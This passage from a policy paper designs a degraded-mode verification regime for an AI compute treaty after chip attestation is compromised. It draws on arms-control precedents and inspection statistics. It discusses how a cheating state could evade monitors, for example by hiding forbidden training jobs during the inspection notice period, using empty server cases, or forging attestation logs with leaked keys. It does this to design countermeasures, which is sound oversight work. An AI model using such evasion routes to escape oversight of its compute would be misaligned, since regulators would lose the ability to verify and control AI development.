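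A lower ceiling is cheaper, but it can make the verifier's task harder. If the ceiling falls from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, a forbidden run needs only a tenth as much computing, and a power meter still cannot distinguish it from permitted work. However, the lower ceiling leaves a margin for error, because a tap that underestimates a run by half will still expose a run of 10^26 operations. It also makes violations easier to recognise, because inspectors who find a whole site training one model for weeks do not have to work out whether the total is just above or below the normal limit.

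A freeze on changes is worth having in every case, but it leaves existing connections in place. If ten sites already share fast links, they can still train a model together.

Restricting those links would help enforce the lower ceiling physically. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so their draft would let officials limit connection speeds. Suppose all traffic leaving a site must pass through a sealed device that carries one gigabit a second. If each of 10,000 chips produced 1,000 fragments of text a second, at four bytes each, their output would use about a third of that capacity. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 4.4 hours to send. Ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds, so it would be impossible over such a connection.

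This is a delay more than a barrier. Some training methods exchange updates only rarely, so couriers could carry them on disks. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities, but engineers would still know the methods that already exist.

### Earlier periods of restraint

The United States and the Soviet Union kept informal limits on their nuclear forces for nine years. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Shortly before the agreement expired in October 1977, each government announced separately that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while they negotiated a successor. They signed the successor, SALT II, in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but each government said it would respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did. This restraint survived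 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and repeated American accusations of cheating. It ended on the American side in November 1986, when the Air Force deployed a cruise-missile bomber that put the United States over one of the limits.

Satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers throughout those years, so SALT had working verification even though it lacked legal force. An AI agreement with broken attestation would have legal force but not working verification. SALT is therefore good evidence that rivals will keep informal limits when they can see each other doing so, but much weaker evidence that they will keep limits when they cannot.

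North Korea froze its plutonium program after inspectors had already lost evidence of past production. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that kept the IAEA from reconstructing how much plutonium the reactor had made. Under the Agreed Framework with the United States that October, North Korea froze the reactor, two larger ones under construction and its reprocessing plant. In return it received fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze on site, and the two governments put off settling how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

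The plutonium freeze held for eight years, but it did not stop secret work on uranium enrichment. The United States accused North Korea of that work in 2002. The oil shipments stopped, and that December North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. It still had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and it tested a bomb in 2006. A data centre would restart much faster than a reactor, so an AI standstill would give even less protection once it ended. The unloaded fuel is also a good reason to secure the logs before negotiating anything else.

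The interim deal with Iran, the Joint Plan of Action, took effect in January 2014 for six months, renewable by mutual consent. Iran capped uranium enrichment at 5%, diluted or converted its stock of 20% material, and agreed not to install more centrifuges. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants, and Iran received some of its frozen money in instalments. The parties extended the deal until a full agreement replaced it in January 2016, and the IAEA found that Iran had carried out its main commitments. The short terms and instalments gave both sides a reason to keep complying. An AI standstill could copy both features, but the Iran deal also increased inspection.

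New START is the closest precedent, because both sides said they would keep to its limits after most of the checking had stopped. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them during the war in Ukraine. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data, but promised to respect the numerical limits, including the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States then withheld its own data.

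American intelligence could still check part of this promise. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly. Satellites can see a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile carries. Inspectors used to check warhead numbers by looking at up to ten missiles a year. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, three annual reports in a row could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit.

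New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to keep the limits for another year. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. An American official said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL. By July, Russia's ambassador in Geneva was complaining that the United States had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads, though it was not yet talking about a direct increase (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). On 5 December, Lavrov doubted that reviving the old agreements would be useful, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).

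For three years, then, each side could rule out a large breach by the other but not a small one. That was tolerable because a few extra warheads make little difference between arsenals of this size. But a single forbidden training run could matter a great deal while using only a small share of a party's chips. An AI standstill therefore needs limits that the remaining instruments can check with a wide margin, not just a promise to keep the old ceiling.

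### The shutdown default in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft is stricter. Under Article VII, if the agreement's technical body could not verify that chips were doing only permitted work, their operators would have to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved monitoring would confirm that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that current chips probably have flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. The parties would therefore probably have to monitor the chips continuously on site or keep them off until remote methods matured.

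An economy that depended on AI might not withstand such a shutdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and hope that engineers could fit them to existing chips in another one or two. A shutdown of three to seven years would outlast many of the chips. It would also harm companies that had never trained a large model, along with their customers, who would have had no part in the failure.

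Scher and colleagues can reply that the rule applies only to chips that nobody can verify. An operator could avoid it by accepting resident inspectors, as American nuclear plants already do. They also offer milder restrictions, such as the slower connections, that would let existing models keep running. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they see a shutdown as far less harmful than an undetected project. This argument will persuade only governments that share their estimate of the risk.

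The threat of a shutdown could also give site owners a reason to install independent taps before any failure, if the treaty lets sites with taps stay on when attestation breaks.

The replies are strongest for a short shutdown of a few suspicious sites and weaker when one flaw affects every chip on both sides. Two resident inspectors at each of 100 sites would require 200 people, but each party in the running example has only 60. The rule might also fail politically. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members of the draft's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions. If a flaw threatened to close most data centres in both countries, both would have a reason to use that veto, which might leave no restraint at all. A milder rule that governments would obey is probably safer.

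### How long a standstill should last

A fixed end date for the standstill puts pressure on engineers and officials to finish the repair, and reassures companies that they will get their chips back. It also rewards stalling, because a party that wanted to escape the limits could delay inspections and dispute each repair until the standstill expired. If it expired a week before the repair was ready, that party's fleet could do enough computing in that week for two runs at the ceiling.

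Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a training threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is a sensible limit on one official's power. But since the council decides by unanimous consent, either government could end an emergency standstill by not consenting to extend it.

An open-ended standstill has the opposite weakness. A state that was ahead in AI might keep finding fault with the repair to prolong the freeze on its rival's progress. Officials might also come to see the temporary ceiling as normal, and companies would then stop expecting it to rise.

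Tying the end of the standstill to evidence would reduce both problems. Each site could return to the normal rules once its repaired chips had passed their trial or its owner had installed taps that did not depend on the leaked keys. A party that stalled would keep its own sites under restriction, and its rival could not block their release, because a majority of the neutral laboratories would judge the repair. Dates could still force governments to review progress, but the limits should tighten if a date is missed, so that nobody gains by waiting.

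### Terms for A and B

The following terms assume that the taps at 20 sites work independently of the chips.

| Activity | 80 sites without taps | 20 sites with taps |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | None above 10^24 operations | None above 10^25 for 30 days while experts test the taps, then the normal ceiling |
| Larger runs under way | Save and stop within two days | Save and stop until the taps pass |
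| Existing models | Continue, with a hash on deposit | Continue, with a hash on deposit |
| Links to other data centres | Blocked; user traffic goes through a sealed, slow line | No new links |
| Moving chips | Only to replace broken ones, with inspectors present | The same |
| Logs and firmware | No deletion; updates only after sealing a copy | The same |

The bans on starting new large runs, moving chips and deleting logs would take effect on the day of a provisional finding. The other restrictions would follow when the expert panel confirmed a Grade 3 failure. Sites that serve video would need a faster line, which their owners could get only by installing taps.

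Once in place, the slow lines would mostly confine a cheater to one site at a time. An average site would need 290 days for a run at the ceiling, while inspectors could visit every site once in about eight weeks. A site with 50,000 chips could finish in 58 days, so inspectors should start with the largest sites.

The standstill would last 60 days at a time and renew automatically for any site not yet released. If a site was still unrepaired after 180 days, its owner would have to divide it into blocks of 1,000 chips with only slow connections between them. A block that size can run today's models, but it would need 29 days for a training run at the temporary ceiling of 10^24 and almost eight years for one at the normal ceiling. Most services could continue for the three years it might take to get new chips.

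Frontier training could also continue, because the 200,000 chips at each party's tapped sites could complete about 25 runs a year at the normal ceiling. This exception would end if the taps turned out to share the chips' flaw.

The slow lines are the most urgent part, and people have to install them. If a party's 60 inspectors worked in pairs and each pair spent three days on a site, they could fit the devices at all 80 sites in nine days, but they could inspect almost nothing else in that time.

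## Replacing the lost evidence with more on-site inspection

The parties rely mainly on inspectors to check the standstill. *Surge inspection* is a temporary increase in the number, speed or depth of on-site inspections to replace lost evidence. It needs little new technology, so it can start while engineers work on the repair. But in the running example, each party's 60 inspectors would have to make up for the lost records from a million chips.

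### What inspectors can learn in a data centre

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Whether the declared chips are on site | Undeclared chips somewhere else |
| Tracing cables | Which chips can train a model together | Links that engineers add later |
| Testing power meters | Whether the site's power use fits its chips | Which job used the power |
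| Reading stored logs | What the operator recorded | Records that were false from the start |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Whether that work was real | Work that the operator did not declare |

New START inspectors did something similar to a chip count. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that they could read the serial numbers on missiles and bombers and compare them with a shared database. Chips are harder to see because they sit inside closed servers, and a cheat could leave empty cases in place of servers it had moved. If a tenth of a site's server cases were empty, opening 29 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one.

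Re-running work is harder. The operator hands over a saved copy of a model from partway through training, with the code and the next portion of data. A separate computing cluster repeats that stretch of training, and the inspectors compare the result with the operator's next saved copy. Both sides have to trust the cluster with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Recognising code and data designed to pass such a test is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

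If engineers solved these problems, a few samples would be enough. To finish a forbidden run within a year, an average site would have to spend about 80% of its capacity on it and file false declarations for that time. Inspectors who checked three randomly chosen stretches of declared work would then have about a 99% chance of picking at least one that was falsely declared.

All these checks show the site's condition during the visit, but reveal much less about its past. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here because nuclear work leaves physical traces. On visits in 2019 and 2020, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared. A chip keeps no such trace of last month's calculations. Logs, saved models and power readings may survive, but reconstructing past use from them takes too long to help during a surge.

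### How many sites to visit

Suppose that A hides a violation at 5 of its 100 sites, and that a visit to any of the five always finds it. B chooses sites at random and visits 45. It misses the violation only if all five sites are among the 55 that nobody visits. The chance of that is

55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 = 4.6%

so B has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 12 teams and a week for each visit, this takes four weeks. If only one site hides a violation, B needs 95 visits for the same chance, which take eight weeks.

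More generally, if *K* of *N* sites hide a violation and B wants to find at least one with probability *P*, the number of visits is approximately

n = (1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)) × (N − (K − 1)/2)

Inspectors sometimes miss violations. If a visit to a site with a violation fails to find it 20% of the time, the same 45 visits have only a 90% chance of success. A may also be able to clean a site between the notice and the team's arrival. The table gives the number of visits B needs for a 95% chance, assuming that the teams visit every site once before starting a second round and that visits succeed or fail independently.

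| Conditions | 5 guilty sites | 1 guilty site |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit finds the violation | 45 visits, 4 weeks | 95 visits, 8 weeks |
| Visits miss it 20% of the time | 56 visits, 5 weeks | 194 visits, 16 weeks |
| The same, and A cleans the site in time on half the visits | 121 visits, 10 weeks | 590 visits, 49 weeks |

Five average sites working together could finish a forbidden run in a little over eight weeks, and one site alone in about 41. In the first two rows, B would probably find the violation before the run was complete. In the third, the search takes longer than the run in both cases. Preventing clean-ups therefore helps B more than moderately increasing the number of inspectors.

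Assuming that the visits are independent favors B, because a team that misses a concealed room once will probably miss it again. A second visit should therefore use different people and, if possible, different methods.

Visiting every site once before returning to any also has a weakness, because an operator who has just had a visit knows that the next one is weeks away. B could instead draw 12 sites at random each week from the full list. Its chance of catching a single guilty site within eight weeks would fall from 96% to 64%, even if visits always detected violations. But over the 41 weeks that the site needs, the chance would be above 99%, and no operator could ever be sure that the next visit was weeks away.

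Once the network taps at 20 sites have passed their tests, the teams could concentrate on the other 80. They would need 36 visits to find a violating site if there were five, or 76 if there were only one, saving one to two weeks.

### How much warning to give

An operator can switch from a forbidden job to a permitted one in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Moving the chips is much slower. Ten crews, each removing two servers an hour, would need more than two days to empty an average site. Inspectors who give a day's notice can therefore still catch missing or surplus chips, but even a few hours' notice gives an operator enough time to hide a forbidden job.

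The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* at any site in another member's territory. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice of the location before the team lands. After the landing, the state has up to 12 hours to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, up to 36 to bring the team to the perimeter, and up to 108 to let it inside. Inspectors may not search people or their personal cars as they leave. Chemical residues can be hard to remove in that time, but under the same rules an employee could legally carry the evidence out of a data centre.

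The nuclear treaties handled the timing better. New START required 32 hours' notice of a team's arrival, but the team named the site only after landing, so the host did not know which site to prepare. An AI agreement could shorten the remaining delay by keeping teams in the host country throughout the surge.

It could also separate sampling from the visit by applying Cankaya's hashing method to jobs instead of traffic. The sealed device that slows a site's outside connection could request hashes of the running jobs at random times, and inspectors could check some of them days later. An operator might prepare false jobs in advance, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared jobs account for the site's power use.

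### How existing regimes increase inspection

After a seal breaks or a camera fails, IAEA inspectors count the containers, weigh or scan a random sample, and sometimes send material to a laboratory. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 places. Nuclear Engineering International reports that its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. One round of visits to A's 100 sites would take 3,500 inspector-days, about a quarter of the IAEA's 2023 total if the IAEA counts each inspector's days separately.

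The IAEA also has stronger rights. *Complementary access* lets inspectors visit places outside the routine programme, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. A *special inspection* goes further, but in practice it needs the state's agreement. The agency has rarely asked for one, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

Iran shows the risk of delayed re-measurement. After the military attacks of June 2025, inspectors lost access to nearly all of its nuclear sites. By November they had returned to many undamaged facilities but not to the ones that had been attacked, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency warned in a report that month that the longer it could not verify the declared material, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about it at all.

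No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the procedure should be the best model for a surge in on-site inspection. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the Executive Council of the OPCW, which enforces the convention, can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that governments held back even over Syria because they thought a request carried too much political risk and feared that a failed inspection would damage the procedure itself. The OPCW instead sent fact-finding missions with Syria's consent. This got inspectors into the country, but their powers depended on what Syria and later Russia would support.

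The same reluctance may be affecting the response to Sudan. In November 2026 the Executive Council was examining allegations that the Sudanese army had used chlorine (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*). According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, some members had asked Sudan for an explanation, a milder step than demanding an inspection.

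*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), concludes that an AI treaty should not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another. It proposes technical triggers that start an inspection automatically. Automatic triggers suit a no-fault failure especially well, because the inspections respond to a broken instrument and require no accusation.

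New START limited inspections to 18 a year, including the ten warhead checks (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The earlier START treaty allowed 28, but each visit under New START could cover more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A quota like this can deter cheating when satellites monitor the rest of the force. It would be far too low to replace attestation, because 18 visits to A's 100 sites would have a 64% chance of finding at least one guilty site if there were five, and an 18% chance if there were only one.

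START also allowed some inspections only after a particular event. After one side sent its mobile missiles out of their bases for an exercise, the other could inspect up to 40% of the bases involved, chosen at random. Both governments had agreed to these inspections before either knew when they would take place, and an AI agreement should aim for the same kind of advance consent. If five of A's sites were violating the agreement, visiting 40 of its sites at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of the five.

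### People, visas and access to private sites

The existing inspectors will be busy fitting the slow lines for nine days, and if the flaw is in the firmware, they will later spend more than eight weeks watching chips generate new keys. If each party had a reserve of another 60 people, it would have 24 teams, enough for 45 visits in two weeks or 95 in four.

Recruiting the inspectors could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors and loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But most of the work in a surge is counting servers, tracing cables and testing meters, which electricians and data-centre technicians can do, so each team may need only one person who can judge a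 training log.

Sixty reservists on full-time pay of $130,000 would cost $7.8 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of a full shutdown. The parties should still pay in advance, because a reserve that depends on yearly contributions might not exist when they need it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid. Reservists should also make some of the routine visits each year so that they don't have to learn the work during a crisis.

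Visas could delay even a well-trained team. To avoid this, the Chemical Weapons Convention has states receive inspectors' names in advance and gives them 30 days to accept or refuse each one. New START took the same approach to aircraft, allowing ten days to object to a type of plane. An AI agreement could require states to issue multi-year visas to everyone on the approved list, including reservists, and bar new objections during a surge unless the host accepts a replacement from the same list.

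Most data centres belong to companies, which have their own legal rights. Under American rules for chemical inspections, a private site has four hours to consent, and if it does not, officials help to seek a warrant, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Those hours would be enough to hide a forbidden job. Governments could avoid the delay by making consent to inspection a condition of a data centre's licence. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat plants are already barred from slaughtering animals unless government inspectors are present.

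### Secrets, military sites and spying

A state might also keep inspectors out because of what they could learn. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists some examples: how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. A surge in inspections would give a rival this information about every site within weeks, and an intelligence agency would be tempted to put its own people on the inspection teams.

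The usual answer is *managed access*, in which the host may cover or withhold sensitive things but must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that they are harmless. The chemical convention lets a host remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random. Random selection would work well in a data centre. Inspectors could pick 3 of a site's 12 halls, and the host would not know which ones to prepare. But the convention specifically allows the host to shroud computers, which are what inspectors come to a data centre to see. An AI agreement should let the host cover screens and labels that identify customers, but not serial numbers, cables or meters.

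Military sites need a stricter version. Inspectors from neutral countries could do the counting there and report only whether the result matches the declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from challenge inspection teams. Earlier treaties suggest that neutral inspectors are most useful in tense cases. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that states inspect each other directly under 95% of the verification provisions in bilateral agreements, but that international bodies carry out 9 of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection in its data. If a government will not admit even neutral inspectors, it could switch the site off, and a team outside could confirm the shutdown from the power supply and the cooling system.

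A lottery could choose most of the inspection sites to make spying harder. Each government would deposit a hash of a secret random number and reveal the number only when the inspection teams were ready to travel. The combined numbers would determine the sites, so the inspecting country could not aim its visits at the host's most interesting laboratories, and the host could not predict where inspectors would go. The inspecting country would still need to choose some sites itself to follow up suspicious readings.

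Daley also asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For instance, both sides could approve every instrument in advance and keep identical copies of all notes and readings. These measures control what inspectors record better than what they remember, and Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. Fixed end dates would at least keep a surge in inspections from becoming a permanent source of intelligence.

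### Inspection rights for A and B

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. Parties to an AI agreement could try to avoid haggling over the number of visits by agreeing on the chance of detection they want, such as 95% if five sites are in violation, and using the formula to calculate how many visits that requires. They would still have to bargain over the percentage, but they could do that before any verification layer failed.

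The following rights would take effect when the expert panel confirmed a Grade 3 failure.

| | Normal operation | Degraded mode |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to each party | 2 a week | 12 a week, then 24 when the reserve arrives |
| Notice | Site named 24 hours ahead | Site named once the team is in the country, with entry within six hours |
| Choice of sites | By the inspecting party | Three-quarters by lottery, the rest by the inspecting party |
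| Checks | Chip counts, seals and meters | The same, plus cables, logs and re-run samples |
| Military sites | Meters only | Neutral inspectors, or a confirmed shutdown |

Each site would return to normal inspection when its standstill ended. The first visits, to the largest sites, would take place outside the lottery.

### Whether access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology, and this is most convincing for locating chips. They judged in 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while secure location reports from the chips themselves were at least two years away. They also suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with only slow links between groups, similar to the blocks in the standstill terms. Inspectors need physical access to check this, but they do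 not need to know what the chips are running.

Access is a much weaker substitute for a continuous record of computation. Twelve teams can be at only 12 of A's 100 sites at once, so they see about 12% of its chips in any week. Ansari notes that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so the 80 sites without taps would need 400, more than six times B's present staff. Even then, an inspector standing beside a rack could not tell a forbidden job from a permitted one. Cameras would reduce the number of people needed, but they could not distinguish the jobs either.

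Scher and Thiergart also assume strong political will worldwide, comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A technical failure with no proven cheating might not produce that level of will, which is another reason to agree on access beforehand.

Their view is strongest when the temporary rules cover physical things. Inspectors can see whether a fast cable leaves the building, but not whether a training run stayed below 10^26 operations. During the INF dispute at Votkinsk, opening the canister worked because inspectors could recognise the missile by eye. The standstill should therefore rely as far as possible on cables, chip counts and power. For questions that only a re-run can answer, the parties need a trusted cluster in place before the failure, since a cheater could probably finish a forbidden run long before a new cluster was built.

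## Judging past compliance when the old evidence no longer counts

The standstill and the extra inspections apply to what A and B do from now on. But each state has already accepted 18 months of records as proof of the other's compliance, and anyone with an extracted key could have forged them. The parties must decide how far they can still rely on those findings, and whether either state now has to account for the gap in the evidence.

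### What the lost records were worth

Suppose B gave A a 10% chance of cheating before seeing any evidence. If A cheated, attestation would miss it 2% of the time, and the other layers, working independently, would miss it 50% of the time. An honest party always passes.

Out of 1,000 states like A, 100 would cheat, and one of those would pass both checks (100 × 0.02 × 0.5). All 900 honest states would also pass. One of the 901 states with clean results would therefore be a cheat, so the chance that A cheated is about 0.1%.

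If attestation turns out to be worthless, the other layers alone let 50 cheats through. The chance that A cheated is then 50 in 950, or about 5%. That is nearly 50 times higher than before, but still about half of B's original 10%. Losing evidence of innocence can move B back toward its original suspicion, but not beyond it. The discovery of the flaw is not itself evidence of guilt, because a researcher was just as likely to find it if A was honest.

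The flaw made attestation worthless only against a party that could exploit it. If there was a 20% chance that A could, attestation would have missed cheating by A 21.6% of the time (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 2%), and the chance that A cheated is about 1.2%.

| Chance that A could exploit the flaw | Chance that A cheated, given clean results |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
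| 100% | 5.3% |

The table assumes that knowing about the flaw would not have made A more likely to cheat. If it raised A's chance of cheating from 10% to 30%, the 1.2% would rise to about 3.5%.

The most useful question for B is therefore who knew of the flaw and when. If A had a 1.2% chance each month of secretly finding it, the chance that A knew of it is 7% by the sixth month and 20% by the eighteenth, so the early records have lost less of their value than the late ones. Dated laboratory notes and the chipmaker's old bug reports could help narrow down who knew and when, although an intelligence agency that knew of the flaw would have hidden that well.

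A's behaviour after the discovery can be evidence of whether it cheated. If a cheating party is three times as likely as an honest one to refuse access to its stored logs, a refusal would raise the probability that A cheated from 5% to about 14%.

### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union spent 14 years on a similar problem. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they were observing it from 1976. The United States measured Soviet tests with seismometers outside the Soviet Union. The instruments worked, but analysts converted the readings into kilotons incorrectly.

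They had learned the relation between the size of a seismic wave and the yield of a bomb largely from American tests in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits that energy well, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an early warning of this problem. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

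The remedy is to subtract a correction from the magnitude of each Soviet test before applying the Nevada formula. For large explosions, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give that formula as

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had a magnitude of about 6.2. With no correction, the formula gives a yield of about 630 kilotons. With the 0.2 correction the US government adopted in 1977, it gives 355 kilotons, and with the 0.45 that Evernden and Marsh thought right for Kazakhstan, it gives 173. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same recording that a test was at four times the limit or slightly above it.

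Air Force analysts began reporting Soviet tests above the limit when the treaty took effect in 1976. The Carter administration complained in private, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the analysts' scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This made the analysts less likely to miss a violation but more likely to accuse an honest party. From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The accusations continued even after the CIA, as Gordon (1986) reported in The New York Times, concluded that the old estimates were too high and changed its method.

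Both sides of the argument called the 1977 correction political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) objected that the Carter White House, instead of confronting Moscow, had ordered a method that halved the estimates. Evernden and Marsh objected that officials had set the correction too low by "bureaucratic fiat".

Heritage's best argument did not depend on the correction. Waves from the same site pass through the same rock, so analysts could reliably compare one Soviet test with another, and the tests after 1978 were about twice as large as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests were at the limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. If the later ones were at the limit, Moscow had used less than half its allowance for almost three years, which Heritage found hard to believe. Later work suggests that Moscow did hold back. Sykes (1991) recalculated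 the yields from old recordings in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* and found no test above 120 kilotons at the site between July 1973 and June 1979.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the charges that Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests measured the same way. Honest testing near the limit would produce this result, because about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons will give a higher reading. With the measurement error that officials quoted at the time, a country that carried out 20 tests at the limit had a 92% chance of at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore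 looked at the whole pattern and found it consistent with compliance. The report also reproduced calculations by Sykes and colleagues, in which the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons.

The same study explains which errors help a cheat. Random error does not, because it is as likely to exaggerate a test as to hide it. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and the chance of three such tests all being measured that low was about one in 64,000. A systematic error can help, but only if it favours the cheat and the cheat knows about it. The flaw in the attestation keys is a systematic error of this kind, which is why it matters so much what A knew about it.

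Van der Vink and Paine report that William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, told Congress in June 1988 that Soviet violations were likely. His reason was that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But weak evidence that a country complied does not establish that it broke the treaty.

The two governments then tested their methods on each other's bombs to settle the disagreement over verification that was holding up ratification, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In August and September 1988, each country set off one bomb while the other's scientists measured it on site, using a cable that the shock wave crushed in a nearby hole. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that this method, which Washington favoured, put the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit.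 Soviet seismologists put it at 140, and the State Department declared that it complied. The American team reportedly put the Soviet bomb at 115 kilotons, and the Soviet team put it at 122.

In February 1990 the US government softened its accusation, reporting only that "past evidence suggested" breaches. New rules let each side measure the other's larger tests on site, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

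Sykes still could not fully clear the Soviet Union. The 1991 study combined two types of seismic wave and estimated that five tests conducted under the treaty were above the limit, at 157 to 170 kilotons. All five estimates were consistent with compliance, but breaches of 10% or less remained possible. The method could detect a larger breach, since it put a 1973 test, from before the treaty, at 193 kilotons. Sykes also derived the formula without the recently published Soviet yields, then checked those yields against it. For two large tests that Soviet scientists had put at 165 and 140 kilotons, the recordings gave 154 and 138. An AI panel could test a party's account of its past in the same way, by making its own estimate without that party's figures before comparing the two.

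Seismologists could correct the record because the recordings were genuine and only the conversion was wrong. A forged attestation record contains no true measurement to recover. The parties can reinterpret old power readings or network samples only if somebody kept the raw data.

The dispute is also a reason not to let each government judge compliance alone. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, blame a conflict of interest, since the American institutions that decided whether testing limits were verifiable also opposed further limits.

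### How courts handled evidence that failed in bulk

Courts have had to reconsider thousands of findings at once. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, admitted to tampering with samples and reporting results for some that she had never tested. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that defendants did not have to prove misconduct in their own case if Dookhan had signed the test certificate. Those who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have chosen a trial if they had known about her misconduct. Reviewing the cases one by one proved too slow. In January 2017 the court gave prosecutors 90 days to identify the cases they could not or would not prove again with untainted evidence. They dropped more than 21,000 and kept a few hundred.

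The court had also ruled in 2015 that defendants who won a new trial could not face a heavier charge or sentence than they had accepted in their plea. Without that protection, people with good grounds for a challenge might have been afraid to bring one. The safe harbour for states that report a flaw serves the same purpose.

Denmark's case was closer to a no-fault failure. In 2019 the police found that their software had lost or distorted data when it converted phone companies' records, so some phones appeared to be in the wrong place. The authorities ordered a review of about 10,700 cases going back to 2012. They also barred prosecutors for two months from using phone location data and released about 30 people from custody. They stopped relying on the tool immediately, but did not assume that every old verdict was wrong.

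These precedents differ from an AI agreement because courts presume innocence, and a treaty doesn't unless the parties write that in. When the Massachusetts tests failed, the courts lost evidence of guilt and could fall back on that presumption, whereas a treaty whose attestation records fail loses evidence of innocence. Courts also let some guilty people go free because they consider a wrongful conviction worse, but a government that fears a secret training run may consider a missed violation worse than a false accusation.

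### Who should have to prove what

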